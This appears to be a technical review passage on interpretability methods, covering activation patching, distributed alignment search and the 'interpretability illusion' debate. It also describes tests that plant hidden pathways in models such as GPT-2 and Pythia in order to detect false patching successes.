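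Testing edits with several next moves can narrow the choice between them. If two edits lead to the same output after "press" but different outputs after "wait", the output after "wait" shows which one changed the lamp's state. If their outputs match for every prompt and move, a claim about which edit changes what the model normally uses would need evidence from its unedited activations.

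## Detecting success through pathways the model does not normally use

A patch on "keys" can make a model write "is" through a part of the network that plays no role when the model reads "The key near the cabinet". Such a hidden pathway is inactive on natural inputs. The output matches the researcher's prediction, but this isn't evidence of how the model normally chooses its verbs.

### One patch along two unrelated directions

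Patching along a direction has an effect only if the activations for the two prompts differ along that direction and changes along it can affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can meet both conditions by combining two others that each meet only one.

Their example is a network that takes a number x, stores it in three hidden units and outputs the same number:

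h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The unit h₁ also contains the number, but its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
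| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The sum of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction is d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The value along d is 5/√2 in the source run and 1/√2 in the destination run, so the patch adds (4/√2)d = (2, 2, 0). The 2 added to h₁ has no effect, but the 2 added to h₂ counts double and raises the output from 1 to 5. Variation in h₁ has therefore activated h₂, with the same result as if the patch had replaced the number in h₃.

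Copying both h₁ and h₂ from the source run gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. It is therefore a warning sign when copying a direction changes the output but copying the larger activation that contains it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, where the model has to name the person who appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seems to contribute little. Its 3,072 hidden units write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything later.

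The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured the percentage of the correct name's lead that each patch removed. At 100% the two names are level on average, and a negative figure means the patch increased the lead.

| Patch | In the layer-8 MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
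| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly favors the correct name. The test used new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to the training examples doesn't explain the result. With random weights in the MLP, the search found an even stronger direction, which suggests that such directions exist because of the layer's position rather than what it has learned.

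Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the problem in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything a layer contributes at a token has to pass through it. They also show that a common method of editing facts in a model's weights is nearly equivalent to such a patch in many layers of GPT-2 XL, which would explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

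### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common, but regard them as a fact about the geometry of activations, not an illusion. They point out that the test in the table's second row can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the correct direction, yet part of it is disconnected in the technical sense, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

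The same calculation leaves the suspect direction with two-fifths of its effect, so the test would rank the correct direction as more suspicious. Rescaling what remains to unit length doesn't help. With a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer can matter, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that one, so both directions keep their full effect. The test therefore can't separate the two explanations in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units makes the suspect direction look like the correct one. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP as a separate component, for which they have independent evidence.

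Wu and colleagues also question how much harm the MLP direction could do. Patching along it changed GPT-2's answer only 4% of the time, compared with 75% for the direction in the residual stream, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. But removing 47% of the logit difference is substantial in GPT-2, because the correct name is about 33 times as likely as the other. A similar percentage change would be trivial if the difference were small to begin with. Lowering the probability of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would reliably change the answer.

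The evidence from factual recall is weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this method only finds a direction that produces the other prompt's answer, and that many directions could do so.

### Harmless and harmful departures

The patch in the three-unit network works by producing an off-distribution activation, since no input gives h₂ = 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, also found off-distribution activations with patching along a mean difference, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. Such activations are hard to avoid. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first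 coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41 from the origin.

Many departures from normal activations are harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, an unusual value along it changes nothing. If they use only the sign of a value, an unusual size doesn't matter either. A departure becomes harmful when it activates a pathway the model does not normally use and the researcher wants to explain the model's normal computation. The same departure may be acceptable if the researcher claims only that the edit controls the output.

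Grant and colleagues give an example in which one edit succeeds in both ways. A small network assigns an input to class A if any of three later units is active. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero for all natural inputs. The edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to inputs from class B.

| Original activation, class B | After the edit | Active unit | Class |
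|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | First, also active for some natural class-A inputs | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | Third, never active naturally | A |

A success rate would count both rows as correct. Grant and colleagues also show that a hidden pathway that goes unnoticed in one context can change the answer in another. They recommend testing an edit in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves activations in directions that later layers use.

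Their proposed remedy changes how researchers learn the edit. For each training example, they average natural activations that already have the values the edit should produce. If the edit should make the subject singular and leave the distractor plural, for instance, the average would come from sentences with that combination. Training then penalises the distance between the edited activation and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone cut the departure from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned edit transferred better to classes it had not seen.

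The remedy reduces both harmless and harmful departures. Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell which departures were harmful, and they acknowledge that the remedy isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A researcher who suspects that a model doesn't store a property along fixed directions could replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with any reversible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted function of this kind can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it.

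The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, some activation can produce it. A sufficiently complicated function can then identify exactly which inputs the swapped values came from and construct an activation that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the function performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

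The match doesn't require a network that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on indirect object identification in Pythia models with random weights. With rotations, they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find it or that it will work on new inputs. One of the algorithms they tried on a small network stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Still, a high score with a flexible map is weak evidence unless the same kind of map fails on a network with random weights.

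Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this general result but still allows some false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unit, added to a language model, that records whether the subject is "man" or "woman" and has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined value from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" could then change "is" to "are", as though gender determined the verb's number.

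This resembles the patch in the three-unit network, except that the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, so checking for dormant directions would miss it. This example is easy to refute because the unedited model writes "is" after both sentences. A false algorithm that also gave the right answers on unedited text would be much harder to catch. *Parasite Features* reports such false matches in real models on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

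### Planting pathways to know the truth

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so a test for detecting them can't be checked against known cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after sentences such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that".

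Each planted unit responds to one direction u in the input x to a later MLP layer:

a = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and doesn't change the model's answers. An edit that raises u·x above b activates the unit, which can then shift the answer in either direction.

Liu and Chen varied what the planted units act on. In some models, the units write to the output directly. In others, they drive one or 64 existing neurons, which can push those neurons outside their natural ranges. In the hardest version, they drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

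An edit is a false success if the edited model writes "is" with the planted units on but "are" with them off. Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, location and pathway. Each intervention changed the residual stream by patching the whole activation, adding a mean difference, or swapping values along directions learned by distributed alignment search.

### Why distance from natural activations fails

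An edited activation far from any natural one would be an obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen measured how far each edited activation was from the nearest natural activation and from the local pattern that nearby activations form. They scored each measure by the chance that a randomly chosen false success looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

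On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. On the agreement task, neither exceeded 0.62. False successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger edit. Two other, more elaborate measures, including one from Grant and colleagues, did better in some settings but fell below chance in others.

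This gives some reason to doubt that keeping the edited activation close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues propose, will remove false successes.

### Clamping the later units

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the edit. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, over natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the edited run. They then repeat the edited run with each neuron clamped to its range. If the decision depended on activity outside these ranges, much of its margin should disappear:

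score = max(0, margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

The margin is how far the edited model's chosen answer leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit gives "is" a lead of 2.4, clamping reduces this to 0.3, and the typical natural lead is 3. The score is the reduction divided by the natural lead, 2.1/3, or 0.7. A strange value that doesn't affect later neurons gets a score of 0, because clamping then changes nothing. Running the test doesn't require knowing the planted pathways.

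The table shows the results for separating false successes from genuine ones. For the last column, Liu and Chen also tried to catch unusual combinations of ordinary values by moving each layer's activation onto the pattern formed by its nearest natural neighbours before clamping.

| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping, neurons leave their range | Clamping, neurons stay in range | With neighbour patterns, neurons stay in range |
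|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
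| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores in the third column partly follow from how Liu and Chen defined a false success. When a planted unit writes straight to the output, its natural range contains only zero, so clamping switches it off, which nearly matches their definition. They treat these cases as a check that the method works at all. Pathways that stay within their natural range are the more serious test, and no version of the method detected them reliably in every model.

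Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, false successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages in the table are therefore more informative than any one run.

### How often learned directions took the shortcut

Distributed alignment search looks for any direction that produces the desired answer, whether or not that direction is part of the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen ran it on models with planted pathways and counted the successes in which those pathways supplied more than half of the margin. The ranges cover the three kinds of pathway that can push neurons outside their natural ranges.

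| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

A researcher who saw only the success rates would have credited most of the pronoun results to the model's own representation of gender. However, the planted pathways were deliberately strong. These figures show that the search uses a shortcut when one exists, but they are not evidence that ordinary models contain one.

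Liu and Chen also prevented the search from using the direction it had found in the clean model and the 32 main directions of variation. On the pronoun task, the search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, and 76% to 100% of those successes relied mostly on planted pathways.

One experiment on GPT-2 added a penalty for pushing later MLP activations away from their natural patterns. For the unrestricted search on pronouns, the share of successes that relied on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when the search could not use the model's main signal, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

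### Unmodified models and the limits of the check

Liu and Chen then ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted pathways. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, mean differences and unrestricted searches, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes on any task in any model. In Pythia-6.9B, they also barred the search from using the main direction of variation and the direction it had found earlier. The search still succeeded 2,232 times, and they flagged none of these successes. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

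Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen barred the search from one or four main directions, they flagged 49 of 154 and 47 of 155 successes on agreement, about 30%, and 12% to 14% on pronouns. All of these cases came from edits at the final token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. At the same place, the test flagged only 2 of 808 successes from the unrestricted search and none from full patches. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because they can't confirm the cause without planted pathways. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence if other components respond to it.

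The low rates elsewhere do not rule out all reliance on unusual pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes when neurons could leave their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. The test could therefore miss an ordinary model's reliance on unusual combinations of normal values. It also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other tokens. In the two largest models, it covers only every second layer.

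These rates also do not settle the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, because Liu and Chen edited only the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because they expect fewer false successes. Running the same check after edits to the hidden units of an MLP would test their prediction more directly.
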